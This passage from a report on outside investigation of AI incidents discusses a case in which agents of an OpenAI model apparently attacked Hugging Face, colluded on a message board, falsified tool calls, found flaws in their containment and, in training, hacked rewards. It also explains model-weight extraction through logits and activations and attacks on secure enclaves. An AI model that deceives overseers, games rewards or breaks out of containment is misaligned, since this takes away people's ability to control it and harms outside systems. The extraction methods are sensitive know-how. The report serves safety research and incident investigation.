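The investigators could never prompt HPIM. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the jobs that used this family of models and locked down the models' weights. On 25 July, four days before the first visit, it stopped all training and inference on HPIM and on models derived from it. It moved the checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. OpenAI told the investigators that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" HPIM "from research access", and that its own researchers could not use the model either.

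METR and Redwood Research therefore had on-site access but could not re-simulate the main model. The day before they began, METR had published its demand that investigators be able to run every model involved. The Decoder reported that METR also thought the most thorough investigations should include ablation tests, which remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. At OpenAI, METR got the transcripts and the interviews, but not the main model or the training data.

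Disabling the model was a reasonable precaution because it had found new vulnerabilities in the software meant to contain it, and OpenAI was still repairing the damage. But the weights still exist, and OpenAI says it can re-enable affected models for particular jobs in restricted environments, so a re-simulation in a sealed copy of the test environment may still be possible.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the record, but they describe no attempt to re-run the incident with it. A re-run would have shown how Sol tends to behave, not HPIM. OpenAI describes the two models as similar in scale, but it had trained HPIM to be persistent and to work with other agents. That difference probably matters because both traits are suspected causes of the incident.

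The size of the incident partly makes up for the loss. The deletion agent ran once, so only re-runs can show how often it would delete the records. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents had the same opportunity to join the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when it began, over 90% soon joined in. But the agents were reading one another's messages, and one persuasive post could have moved many of them at once, so they can't be treated as 533 independent trials.

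Comparing tasks is cleaner because agents don't choose their tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other. This is good evidence that being stuck led agents to use the board. Longer runs may explain part of the effect, since OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part the longer it let them work.

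Other questions need the model itself:

| Open question | Experiment with HPIM |
|---|---|
| Did agents attack because they thought the scorer would read their transcripts? | Restart them just before they joined, with a note that only the flag counts |
| Did other agents' messages draw them in? | Restart them with the board empty, or without the posts about Hugging Face |
| Would they have given up if they could? | Allow them to report a task as impossible without penalty |
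| Would they have done something worse? | Offer a more harmful shortcut inside a sealed replica |
| Did their written reasoning reflect their motives? | Change the supposed motive and see whether the behaviour changes |

The first experiment matters most for the report's main conclusion. An AI classifier detected an interest in the scorer in 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled this as the primary motive for about 60%, and a search for solutions or for other agents' transcripts as the primary motive for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and even correct labels would describe only what the agents wrote. If an agent attacked Hugging Face just as often after learning that the scorer never reads transcripts, the stated motive would explain very little.

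The fourth question was also outside the agreed scope, so access to HPIM alone would not have settled it.

OpenAI later built its own evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, it found that its production scaffold and system prompt could cut the rate to less than 1% of the baseline. OpenAI does not name the model it tested. If it was not HPIM, the result provides little evidence of how HPIM would have behaved with the same prompt.

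OpenAI is the only source for the causes in training. It searched the reasoning from millions of past runs and found that cheating and probing infrastructure had both become more common during training that contributed to HPIM. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. The account is plausible and more specific than anything the outsiders could offer, but they had neither the data nor the remit to check it. Readers can't check much of it either. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, complains that the company's report contains essentially no verbatim model reasoning.

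### Support that made the data usable

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each dataset. How much they learned depended on what staff had time to collect. On 3 August they sent a detailed list of the data they would need to be sure they had seen all the relevant activity. OpenAI replied that assembling it would take substantial extra time, and chose to continue with the existing data. Most of the data the investigators wanted arrived twelve days later.

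They also needed enough computing capacity to read what they had. A rate limit caps the number of tokens that a user can send to a model each minute. Suppose that each of the 1,300 transcripts contains 3 million tokens, which may be too low, since many ran to several million. At the first limit, reading them all once takes

$$\frac{1{,}300 \times 3{,}000{,}000}{40{,}000{,}000} \approx 98 \text{ minutes}$$

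At the final limit of 400 million tokens a minute, one search of the full set takes about 10 minutes. A person reading 250 words a minute would need almost a century of full-time work to read the set once. The investigators ran twelve separate searches over it, each for a different kind of behaviour. On these assumptions, all twelve would have taken nearly 20 hours at the first limit and about two at the final one. On a two-day visit, only the final limit would leave time to look at the results, notice a mistake and search again.

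OpenAI's safety classifiers also hindered the analysis at first, because they block requests that look like hacking and the transcripts were full of it. OpenAI then let the investigators use Sol without the cybersecurity classifiers, access they call crucial to their work, and also provided a "rail-free" version of the model. An investigator with the same transcripts but only an ordinary customer account would have had trouble getting the model to read them.

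In six days of analysis, three people used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. Few universities or regulators could spend that much on a single incident, so without free credits this kind of investigation would be open mainly to well-funded organisations.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available, so the investigators built an approximation during the second visit and revised it during the third:

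1. They searched for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date.
2. They placed the actions between two such moments at equal intervals.
3. They hid known times one by one and compared each with the estimate from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes.
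4. They asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The times they had read from transcripts were right to within a few seconds, and the estimated ones to within a few minutes.

The third step overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the test mostly covered places where another known time was close by. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. The fourth step is a better check, though a small one, and only the developer could supply the data for it.

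These times would matter again in a re-simulation, because an agent restarted at the moment it found the message board should see exactly the messages that were there then. Agents posted about nine messages a minute on average, so a 12-second error is harmless, but a nine-hour error would add or remove nearly 5,000 messages.

### AI agents as analysts

The transcripts were too long for anyone to read in six days, so the investigators handed most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These analysis agents, which often directed a tree of sub-agents, searched the record, wrote up their conclusions and picked out passages for the humans to read. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also more than three people could check.

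They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early graph. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for falsified tool calls missed several cases, including some by the agent that had founded the message board. Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would not have made most of these errors. They also say they could not have done a comparable investigation in the time available without AI.

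Errors of judgement are harder to find than missing data. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, replied that the first may have overstated the problem because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

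This particularly weakens the investigators' finding that agents rarely and only weakly reasoned about hiding their actions from humans. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, but the evidence comes largely from searches by a model that leans towards charitable readings. It is therefore hard to tell whether such reasoning was rare or the searches missed much of it. The finding that agents falsified tool calls is much more reliable, because the investigators could inspect specific examples.

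Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed, and they feared that reading about colluding agents might encourage it to collude. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that Cotra had the same doubt. It also quotes Greenblatt, who half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

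Investigators could test the agents that read the transcripts by hiding a few with known misconduct among the real ones and counting how many the agents report. They could also have a second model, from a different developer, repeat part of the search. On-site access makes this second check harder, because the records cannot leave the building and the host may not want a competitor's model on its network.

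### On-site pilots announced since

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on-site arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The arrangements concern the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring in general, rather than a particular incident. They could still leave OpenAI with workspaces, devices and procedures that an incident investigator could use at short notice.

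Access varies between programmes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes a six-week stay from early December. OpenAI will supply devices, computing power and desks, and Transluce may bring some of its own tools. Transluce's staff will see raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier training and tests.

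They will also be able to run at least one internal-only model, although the agreement bars them from publishing results about such models. METR and Redwood Research could not do this in August. This access would be more useful for re-simulating incidents if OpenAI extended it to models it has withdrawn after something went wrong.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. An employee investigating an incident can usually look for the next dataset without asking an outside party's permission. Transluce has to request anything beyond the agreed material, and OpenAI decides each time. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI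 declined and how this affected its conclusions.

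## Grey-box and white-box APIs

Investigators using a restricted interface work remotely, and software handles most of the requests that on-site investigators have to make to the developer's staff. The interface accepts only certain inputs and returns only certain outputs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) states that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. The request described below therefore combines proposals with parts that exist separately.

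### One request from start to finish

Suppose the investigator of the deleted records wants to test whether the planted comment caused the deletion.

1. The investigator names the exact model version that ran that night, ideally by the digest of its weights.
2. They submit the transcript up to step 30 in two copies, one with the planted comment and one without, along with the original system prompt and sampling settings.
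3. They submit the analysis: continue each copy 200 times and count the runs in which the agent deletes records from db-main-2.
4. The developer's server checks the investigator's permissions, loads the model and starts the runs. When the agent calls a tool, the server either uses a sandbox on the developer's side or pauses and waits for the investigator's machine to send the result. Pausing suits this case because the affected company can then keep the copy of its database.
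5. A filter checks the type, size and precision of the result, and holds anything unusual for a person to review.
6. The investigator receives two counts and a record of what ran.

The filter can handle this request easily because two counts take up only a few bytes, whereas one layer's activations for a long transcript could take up more than a gigabyte.

The first step is harder for the investigator, because a remote interface doesn't show which model is answering. *Trust from afar* treats this as a statistical problem and measures how many test questions it takes to tell a trusted GPT-2 model from altered versions. It notes that no statistical test alone can rule out the provider switching models during the audit. It proposes attaching a cryptographic proof to each response, which would serve much the same purpose as model version attestation.

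### What each function can answer, and what it can leak

An interface can offer the functions below separately. They run roughly from shallow to deep.

| Function | A question it could answer in the deletion case | What it might leak |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling from a chosen point | How often does the agent delete live records with and without the comment? | Text for training an imitation; secrets in the model's input |
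| Raw chain of thought | Did the agent write that db-main-2 was live? | Better material for an imitation; hidden instructions the agent repeats |
| Token probabilities | How close was the agent to naming the test machine instead? | The model's width and last layer; hidden prompts |
| Activations | Does a probe read "live" at step 44? | Whole weight matrices, if the interface returns the wrong pair of values |
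| Changes to activations | Does strengthening the "live" signal reduce deletions? | The number and size of the model's components |
| Gradients | Which words in the tickets did most to make the delete command likely? | Information about the weights |
| Fine-tuning | Can the model tell live machines from test ones after a few training examples? | A version without safeguards; details of the developer's training methods |

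Even plain text can reveal more than the developer intended. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) examined whether a number hidden in a model's input influences its other output, such as a list of supposedly random numbers. Its attack used such output to recover 82% of four-digit secrets exactly with Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two smaller models never leaked four-digit secrets above chance. If a developer blacks out a customer's four-digit code in the investigator's copy of a transcript but leaves it in the model's input to keep the re-run faithful, the investigator could recover it, perhaps without meaning to. Replacing the code in both places with an invented one of the same form is safer, though it changes the input slightly.

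For the deeper functions, the interface can often return a conclusion instead of the numbers behind it. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, point out that researchers can train a probe without seeing the activations it reads, and can switch off part of a model to see what changes without knowing the original values. In the deletion case, the server could return "live, 93%" without releasing the activations. One researcher they interviewed doubted that this hides enough, since any such interface still reveals the number and size of the model's components.

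Fine-tuning changes the model, so the result applies to a slightly different model from the one in the incident. If a dozen examples are enough to teach the model to recognise live machines, it probably had most of the necessary information already, but this doesn't show whether it used that information at step 44.

### Why outputs can reveal weights

At each position in the text, the model's last step turns a hidden state h, a list of d activations, into one score for every token in its vocabulary. It multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row per token and d columns:

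$$z = W h$$

The vocabulary is usually much larger than d. In a toy model with four tokens and d = 2, the matrix might be

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The hidden state (2, 1) gives the scores (2, 1, 3, 1), and the hidden state (1, 3) gives (1, 3, 4, −2). Any further hidden state gives a combination of these two lists. For example, (3, 4) gives their sum, (3, 4, 7, −1). An outsider who sees only the scores will notice that all later lists are combinations of the first two. From this they can work out that d is 2 and identify the plane, within the four-dimensional space of possible scores, that contains everything the model can output.

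The same reasoning works at full size. If the outsider puts n score lists side by side as the columns of a matrix Q, and H holds the corresponding hidden states, then

$$Q = W H, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(Q) \le d$$

The rank is the number of columns that add something new. Once the outsider has at least d sufficiently varied lists, it equals d, and the columns of Q span the same space as the columns of W. The outsider still can't recover W exactly, because for any invertible matrix G

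$$(WG)(G^{-1}h) = Wh$$

so a different matrix with different hidden states would produce identical scores.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this argument to attack commercial models, with OpenAI's permission. The APIs of the time returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but they let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers used the bias to push four new tokens at a time into the top five, next to a fixed reference token, and worked out how far each one's original score was from the reference token's. For less than $20, they extracted the whole last matrix of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to the ambiguity above. They also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI asked them not to publish. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack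 or make it more expensive.

The attack recovers only a small part of a model. With d = 8,192 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, W holds about 819 million numbers, less than a thousandth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the next layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) gives a reason for a toy network, in which 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix below the last layer could change without affecting any output, so no number of queries would reveal them. Khilar leaves open whether a similar proof holds for realistic models.

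An interface that returns activations can get around this limit. Suppose it returns both the input x and the output y of some matrix M inside the model, where y = Mx. After d independent inputs, the investigator can arrange the inputs as the columns of X and the outputs as the columns of Y, and solve for the matrix:

$$M = Y X^{-1}$$

This recovers M exactly, apart from rounding errors. A transcript of 100,000 tokens supplies far more than the 8,192 input–output pairs required. Casper and colleagues similarly warn that sharing the products of weights and the activations that feed them may allow someone to reconstruct the parameters, though they think sharing a small subset of the weights probably poses little risk. A rule that no weights leave the server is therefore too weak, and the filter has to check which combinations of values an investigator has received over the whole investigation.

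Gradients can reveal just as much about small networks. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2019 attack that used gradients to copy a two-layer network almost bit for bit, but such attacks don't scale to production language models.

### Limits that reduce the leak

The number of scores is the easiest thing to limit. The last-layer attack needs at least d scores for each input, because fewer than d scores generally fit any d-dimensional space equally well. An interface that returns at most 20 scores per input, counted across repeated requests, would therefore stop it. For a public API, Carlini and colleagues see serious drawbacks in such limits, since the provider has to track every customer's queries and catch people who open several accounts. An access programme with three named investigators hardly has this problem. The limit would also barely hinder an investigator, who needs only the probabilities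 of the tokens that distinguish the two machine names to see how close the agent came to choosing the test machine at step 44.

Lower precision gives a model only limited protection. Khilar added random noise to the scores of a toy model with d = 64, and the method recovered the width even when the noise was about as large as the scores. The error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, so noise protects the matrix better than the width. Rounding probabilities to two or three digits would barely affect an investigator's comparison of a likely command with an unlikely one, but it would spoil an estimate for a very rare command.

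The interface should also leave out the option to bias token scores. Carlini and colleagues showed that this option leaks the scores even when the API hides all probabilities, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs it. In principle, this reveals only the differences between scores. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) used rounding errors to recover the absolute values as well, with at most 52 queries for a pair of tokens. An incident investigator loses little without this option unless the original agent ran with such a bias.

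These limits protect the weights, but other information can still leak. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that a classifier could use the top 20 scores, which several commercial APIs offer, to recover attributes of the input that a user might expect to stay hidden. The classifier did better than chance with as few as 100 examples. *Who Trained This Adapter?* (2026) tested defences for small add-on modules that customize a model. Rounding the scores and showing only the top few left the leak about the module's type essentially unchanged. Returning only the final answer reduced that leak to chance but made the service noticeably less useful. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how an attacker can use token probabilities to recover a hidden prompt. This matters less after an incident, because an investigator re-running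 the agent should have its prompt anyway.

### Three designs

A research API is an ordinary programming interface with extra functions for approved users. Bucknall and Trager based their proposal for one on 66 safety papers and interviews with 12 researchers. They recommended that it clearly identify which model is answering and let researchers see output scores, choose the sampling method, fine-tune the model, compare related models and keep using a version after newer ones come out. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also recommends clear and stable versions.

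Commercial APIs still offer much less. According to documentation that *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) cites, Google's Gemini returns probabilities for 20 tokens, while GPT-5 and Anthropic's models return none. One of OpenAI's interfaces also returns probabilities for 20 tokens, so OpenAI's support depends on the model. A developer could build a research API on the software behind its commercial one, but Bucknall and Trager think a separate service may be better if extra security would slow the commercial API for paying customers.

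A fixed list of functions does not suit some investigations. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* argues that researchers can ask only the questions the API's builders foresaw, and that the company needs engineers to add each new function.

*Remote interpretability code.* NNsight, a programming tool, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared computing service, let researchers write their own experiments. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe how it works:

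1. The researcher writes ordinary Python code that says where to read or change values inside the model. Nothing runs yet.
2. NNsight turns the code into an "intervention graph", a list of operations and their connections to the model's own computation, and sends it to the server.
3. The server inserts these operations at the right places and runs the model, which it already has in memory.
4. Only values that the researcher has marked for saving come back.

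In the paper's example, the researcher gives Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three of its neurons to a high value. The model then writes "lie" instead of "truth". The deletion investigator could write a similar experiment that strengthens the "live" signal at step 44 and returns the resulting commands but no activations.

Many researchers can share one copy of a model because no experiment permanently changes it. Garçon, an older internal system at Anthropic, needed a separate copy for every user because it ran arbitrary code. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European service with a compatible design.

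NDIF serves open-weight models, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name the lack of access to closed ones as a key limitation. They consider it technically feasible for companies to adopt the design and keep their parameters secret. The design would need a stricter filter, because NNsight exposes the inputs and outputs of every module, and together these reveal M. A server could inspect the graph before running it and reject requests for such pairs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues already compute comparisons on the server to avoid sending large hidden states over the network, and this would also reduce the leak.

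OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, proposes a *flexible query API*, which would let investigators write any test they like, with the developer approving each one. The developer first publishes mock versions of its model and data, which have the same structure as the real ones but invented contents. The investigator writes and debugs the test on the mock versions, then submits the code. If the developer approves it, the code runs on the real system and the investigator downloads the result. OpenMined compares this with the American government's research data centres, where researchers analyse sensitive statistics in a secure room and leave without their results. After they leave, an employee reviews their code, runs it and sends them the output.

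*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes the same workflow in OpenMined's software, PySyft. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* reports a real use, in which an outside evaluator analysed a developer's private training data without being able to read it. That evaluation did not re-run a model.

For the deletion case, the mock could be a small public model with a few invented tickets and a toy database. The investigator could check that the code restarts the agent at step 30, removes the comment and counts deletions correctly. But if the mock model deletes records at all, the causes will differ from the real model's, so it can't show whether the experiment is a good one. If the real result is surprising, the investigator has to write another test and wait for another approval. If each approval takes a week, a series of experiments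 like Anthropic's could take months.

The approval step also keeps the developer in control. Under OpenMined's design, the company still decides which questions can be asked, which was OpenMined's complaint about fixed APIs. The company also reads the investigator's code before deciding, so it knows what they suspect. Casper and colleagues suggest letting a developer object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate the objection. Investigators need the same right to adjudication when a developer refuses a request.

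### Access levels for new models and old incidents

Charnock and colleagues wanted a common vocabulary for tests of dangerous capabilities, which mostly take place before a model's release. They propose three access levels. Each includes everything in the one before:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about its deployment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Sampling, raw chain of thought, training checkpoints, versions without safety training, safety filters on or off | System prompt; tools and permissions | At least 20 working days |
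| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, filter responses | Also sampling settings and tool configurations | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients, full scores, fine-tuning with a custom objective, full access to filters | Also the scaffold's architecture | More than 20 working days |

Charnock and colleagues classify ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues classify it as white-box or de facto white-box access. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today without significant security risks. In practice, access has fallen short of even AL1 in some respects. For example, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

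The levels fit incidents badly because a re-run needs detailed information about the deployment before it needs much access to the model. To restart the deletion agent, the investigator needs the sampling settings, which come with AL2, and the scaffold, whose architecture comes only with AL3. Counting deletions, however, requires only AL1 access to the model. Charnock and colleagues allow developers to choose a different level for each aspect, so a programme could combine AL1 access to the model with AL3 information about its deployment.

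Even AL3 omits things needed to re-run an incident. It includes a description of the scaffold, but a re-run needs working code from the date of the incident. It also lacks a snapshot of the files and databases that the agent used. None of the three lists mentions the model version from a past event, though Charnock and colleagues argue elsewhere that evaluators need continued access to a model after newer ones replace it. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports a similar arrangement, in which outside evaluators of GPT-5 received secure access to early checkpoints. An incident programme would have to keep such a checkpoint available for months or years.

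The lists also omit restarting a run from a chosen point and writing the first words of the model's reasoning (a form of prefilling). METR, an outside evaluator, used restarts in its 2024 evaluation of GPT-4o. It took failed runs in which the model suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion and resampled those actions to see how much such slips lowered the model's score. In *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 forum debate, one commenter ranks prefilling alongside fine-tuning and access to internals for studying AI systems, as distinct from using them for research.

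Safety filters also need different treatment in an investigation than in testing. Testers turn them off to find out what a model can do, but an investigator first wants them set as they were during the incident, because a filter that interrupted the agent could be part of the cause. The investigator may then want to rerun the incident with the filters off for comparison, or to turn them off for the model that reads the transcripts.

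### How deep access has to go

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. Anthropic's experiments on its own incidents help test whether investigations need it too. The clearest results came from restarts and edits, including the finding that evidence of a real target had little effect on what Mythos 5 did. An interface that returned only text, including the raw chain of thought, would have been enough to produce these results. The activation readings were inconclusive.

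So white-box access does not seem necessary for finding out which part of the input led to an action. The case for needing it is more convincing for other questions.

Rare actions are hard to study by sampling. Suppose that, given everything the agent had written before step 44, the exact delete command had a probability of 0.03%. In 1,000 continuations, the investigator would have a 74% chance of never seeing it. With token probabilities, the server can calculate the figure in one pass by multiplying the probability of each token in the command, given the text before it:

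$$P(\text{command}) = \prod_{i} P(t_i \mid \text{text before } t_i)$$

This is a grey-box function that takes little compute. It covers only one wording of the command after one chain of thought. Other commands would also delete the records, so the true probability of a deletion at that step is at least as high. The investigator still has to sample to find out how often the agent's reasoning leads to that point.

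It is harder to tell a mistake from a knowing act. The investigator could add a label saying that db-main-2 is live and count the deletions again. If the agent stops deleting, it was probably confused. If it continues, it is willing to delete records labelled as live, but it may not have known they were live during the incident. Editing the text can't easily show what the agent had already recognised in the original transcript.

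A probe on the original activations addresses this directly, and changing the activations can test whether the information mattered. Suppose the probe reads "live" at step 44. The investigator weakens that signal, leaves the text unchanged, and counts deletions. They also make a random change of the same size to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. If deletions become more common when the signal is weakened but not after the random change, the agent had the information, and it made deletion somewhat less likely. That would be evidence against a simple mix-up, and it would be hard to get from resampling alone.

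The case for deep access depends on interpretability tools that work. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager in 2023 that no interpretability method was mature enough to support confident claims about safety. The field has advanced since then, but in the 2026 tests by Karvonen and colleagues, activation-reading tools still didn't help predict the effects of edits. Those tests didn't cover simple probes trained for a single question, or direct changes to activations, so they weaken the case without refuting it.

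Gradients would help most in answering METR's question of whether the model might have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigator knows one input that led to harm and wants to find others, and gradients speed up this kind of search. Much of that work resembles ordinary safety testing, and it may be as necessary for newer models as for the old one.

For most incidents, a programme could begin with restarts, raw reasoning and a few token probabilities on the right version of the model. It could reserve probes and changes to activations for cases where text experiments don't settle whether the model knew what it was doing. Deeper access may also become easier to provide. The same commenter in *Model access for third-parties* expects developers to want interfaces that remain safe even if an employee is an adversary, and outside investigators could use them too.

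## Protecting weights, private data and outside systems

Re-running the deletion agent brings together things that their owners normally keep apart. The provider supplies the model, the affected company supplies a copy of its customers' records, and an outsider works with both. The run itself restarts an agent that has already destroyed one database. Six things could go wrong:

| What could go wrong | Who could cause it | Main control | Cost to the investigation |
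|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | State hackers, criminals, a dishonest insider | Weights stay on the developer's servers, behind a slow outgoing connection | Bulky data can't leave, so the analysis has to run on the developer's machines |
| Disclosure of training methods | An investigator who also works with competitors; a careless draft | Access only to what the question requires; review of exported material | Some leads go unexplored, and readers see less of the evidence |
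| Exposure of users' data | Anyone who holds the transcript; the agent itself | Invented substitutes, or a sealed environment | Substitutes change the model's input; sealed environments are hard to debug |
| Misuse of a model without safeguards | A thief with the investigator's key; less probably, the investigator | Expiring accounts, spending limits, logged queries | The developer can read the investigator's hypotheses in the log |
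| Alteration of evidence | The developer, an intruder or the agent | Digests taken on the first day; copies that nobody can overwrite | Little, if someone acts early |
| Harm to outside systems | The agent, when it runs again | Isolated network, imitation services, worthless credentials, a stop procedure | The agent may notice that its surroundings are artificial |

### Stolen weights and leaked methods

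*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) rates the threats to a remote evaluation on two five-point scales, one for the attacker's capacity, from hobby hackers to well-funded state campaigns, and one for how far the threat depends on intent. A government that steals weights through unknown software flaws scores five on both, and an API key that someone posts online by accident scores one on both. Intent matters when choosing a control, because a confidentiality agreement may deter a contractor from leaking secrets deliberately but does little to prevent accidents such as saving a password in the wrong folder.

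A slow connection is one of the simplest protections for weights that Tlaie and Farrell list. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the investigator's workspace can send out only 100 megabytes a day, copying the model would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Reports, counts and quotations fit easily within that limit. The activations from one long transcript take up 131 gigabytes, which is too much to send out, so any probe has to run on the developer's side. An API's outputs still need filters even with a cap on volume, because some small outputs reveal more than their size suggests.

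Training methods need different protection because the valuable part may fit into one sentence, which an investigator could remember. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally carry know-how between them. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk, because developers regularly recruit researchers from their competitors. The comparison is fair, although they concede that developers may be less able to hold outsiders to the rules without legal support.

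The physical controls are old and well understood. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for on-site work. The agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Charnock and colleagues suggest document rooms, escorts, personnel screening and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices. They also suggest temporary accounts that deactivate automatically, and permissions limited to what each person's role requires.

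These safeguards slow an investigation down, and an escort who sits in on interviews may make the developer's engineers less frank. A month-long background check is a nuisance before a product launch, but after an incident the logs could be deleted before the check is finished, because they are often kept for only 30 days. A programme therefore needs to vet people in advance. The developer's staff also have to prepare the rooms, accounts and data, and Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate this work.

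The legal controls come mostly from financial auditing: training in handling confidential material, non-disclosure clauses with penalties, written terms of engagement, and rules against conflicts of interest. Tlaie and Farrell would add data-breach rehearsals, and warn that none of these measures should weaken protection for whistleblowers.

Tlaie and Farrell call on-site work the preferred format for security but "currently unfeasible", because states may regard foreign inspectors as spies and there is no international AI body to send them. These obstacles apply to compulsory inspections across borders. Tlaie and Farrell suggested voluntary visits in the meantime, and METR and Redwood Research made three visits to OpenAI the following year.

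### Users' data and secure enclaves

The affected company may not want the provider to read its customers' records, and the provider won't send its weights to the company. Replacing the real records with invented ones is easy but changes what the model reads. Tlaie and Farrell also list differential privacy, which adds noise to results so that nobody can infer a single person's data from them. It suits statistics about many users better than an inquiry into the effect of one comment planted in one ticket. They say homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting them, is far from ready for modern language models.

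They consider secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments, the most promising option. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the computer's operator can't read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two parties who distrust each other can use one. In the deletion case, it would work like this:

1. *Start the enclave.* The provider, the company or a third party rents a machine with suitable chips. The processor creates a new encryption key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in main memory. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk.
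2. *Measure and sign the software.* As in model version attestation, the chip signs hashes of what it has loaded, here every layer from the firmware up to the application. Its private key derives from secrets that the manufacturer burned into it. The signed report also contains a public key that the enclave has just created.
3. *Check the report.* Each party verifies the report and compares the hashes with those of software it trusts. Ideally, anyone can rebuild that software from public source code and get the same hashes.
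4. *Send the secrets.* The provider sends the weights and the company sends the transcript and the database, over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
5. *Approve and run.* Both parties approve the code. The enclave re-runs the agent, releases the number of deletions to whoever the parties have chosen, and shuts down.

GPUs need protection as well. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hardware in Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips isolates the GPU's own memory and encrypts traffic between the CPU and GPU.

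The signed report, or attestation, proves that a genuine chip loaded exactly those files. It doesn't prove that the files are free of bugs or that the company sent the true transcript. Both parties must still trust the chip's manufacturer, whose lowest-level code is secret, and trust that it won't conspire with the cloud operator against them. The protection also depends on careful configuration. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, software that many cloud operators use to manage their machines, can normally open a session inside a sealed machine and read the data. They address this by releasing the decryption keys only to an application that has passed its own attestation.

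The design treats the edited transcript as private data, which gives an investigator the unusual advantage of testing an explanation without the developer ever learning which one it is. Trask and colleagues also let each party black out parts of its code, as long as those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

Someone with physical access to a machine may still be able to break into its secure enclave. SecurityWeek describes TEE.fail, an attack by researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech that places a device between the processor and its memory. The attack extracts secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, including the keys that sign attestations, which the researchers could use to run AI workloads without protection on Nvidia's hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that fixing the underlying weakness requires new processors, and that well-guarded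 data centres are harder to attack in this way. If the enclave is in the provider's own building, this reassures the provider much more than the affected company, because the provider can reach the machine.

### What the enclave pilots achieved

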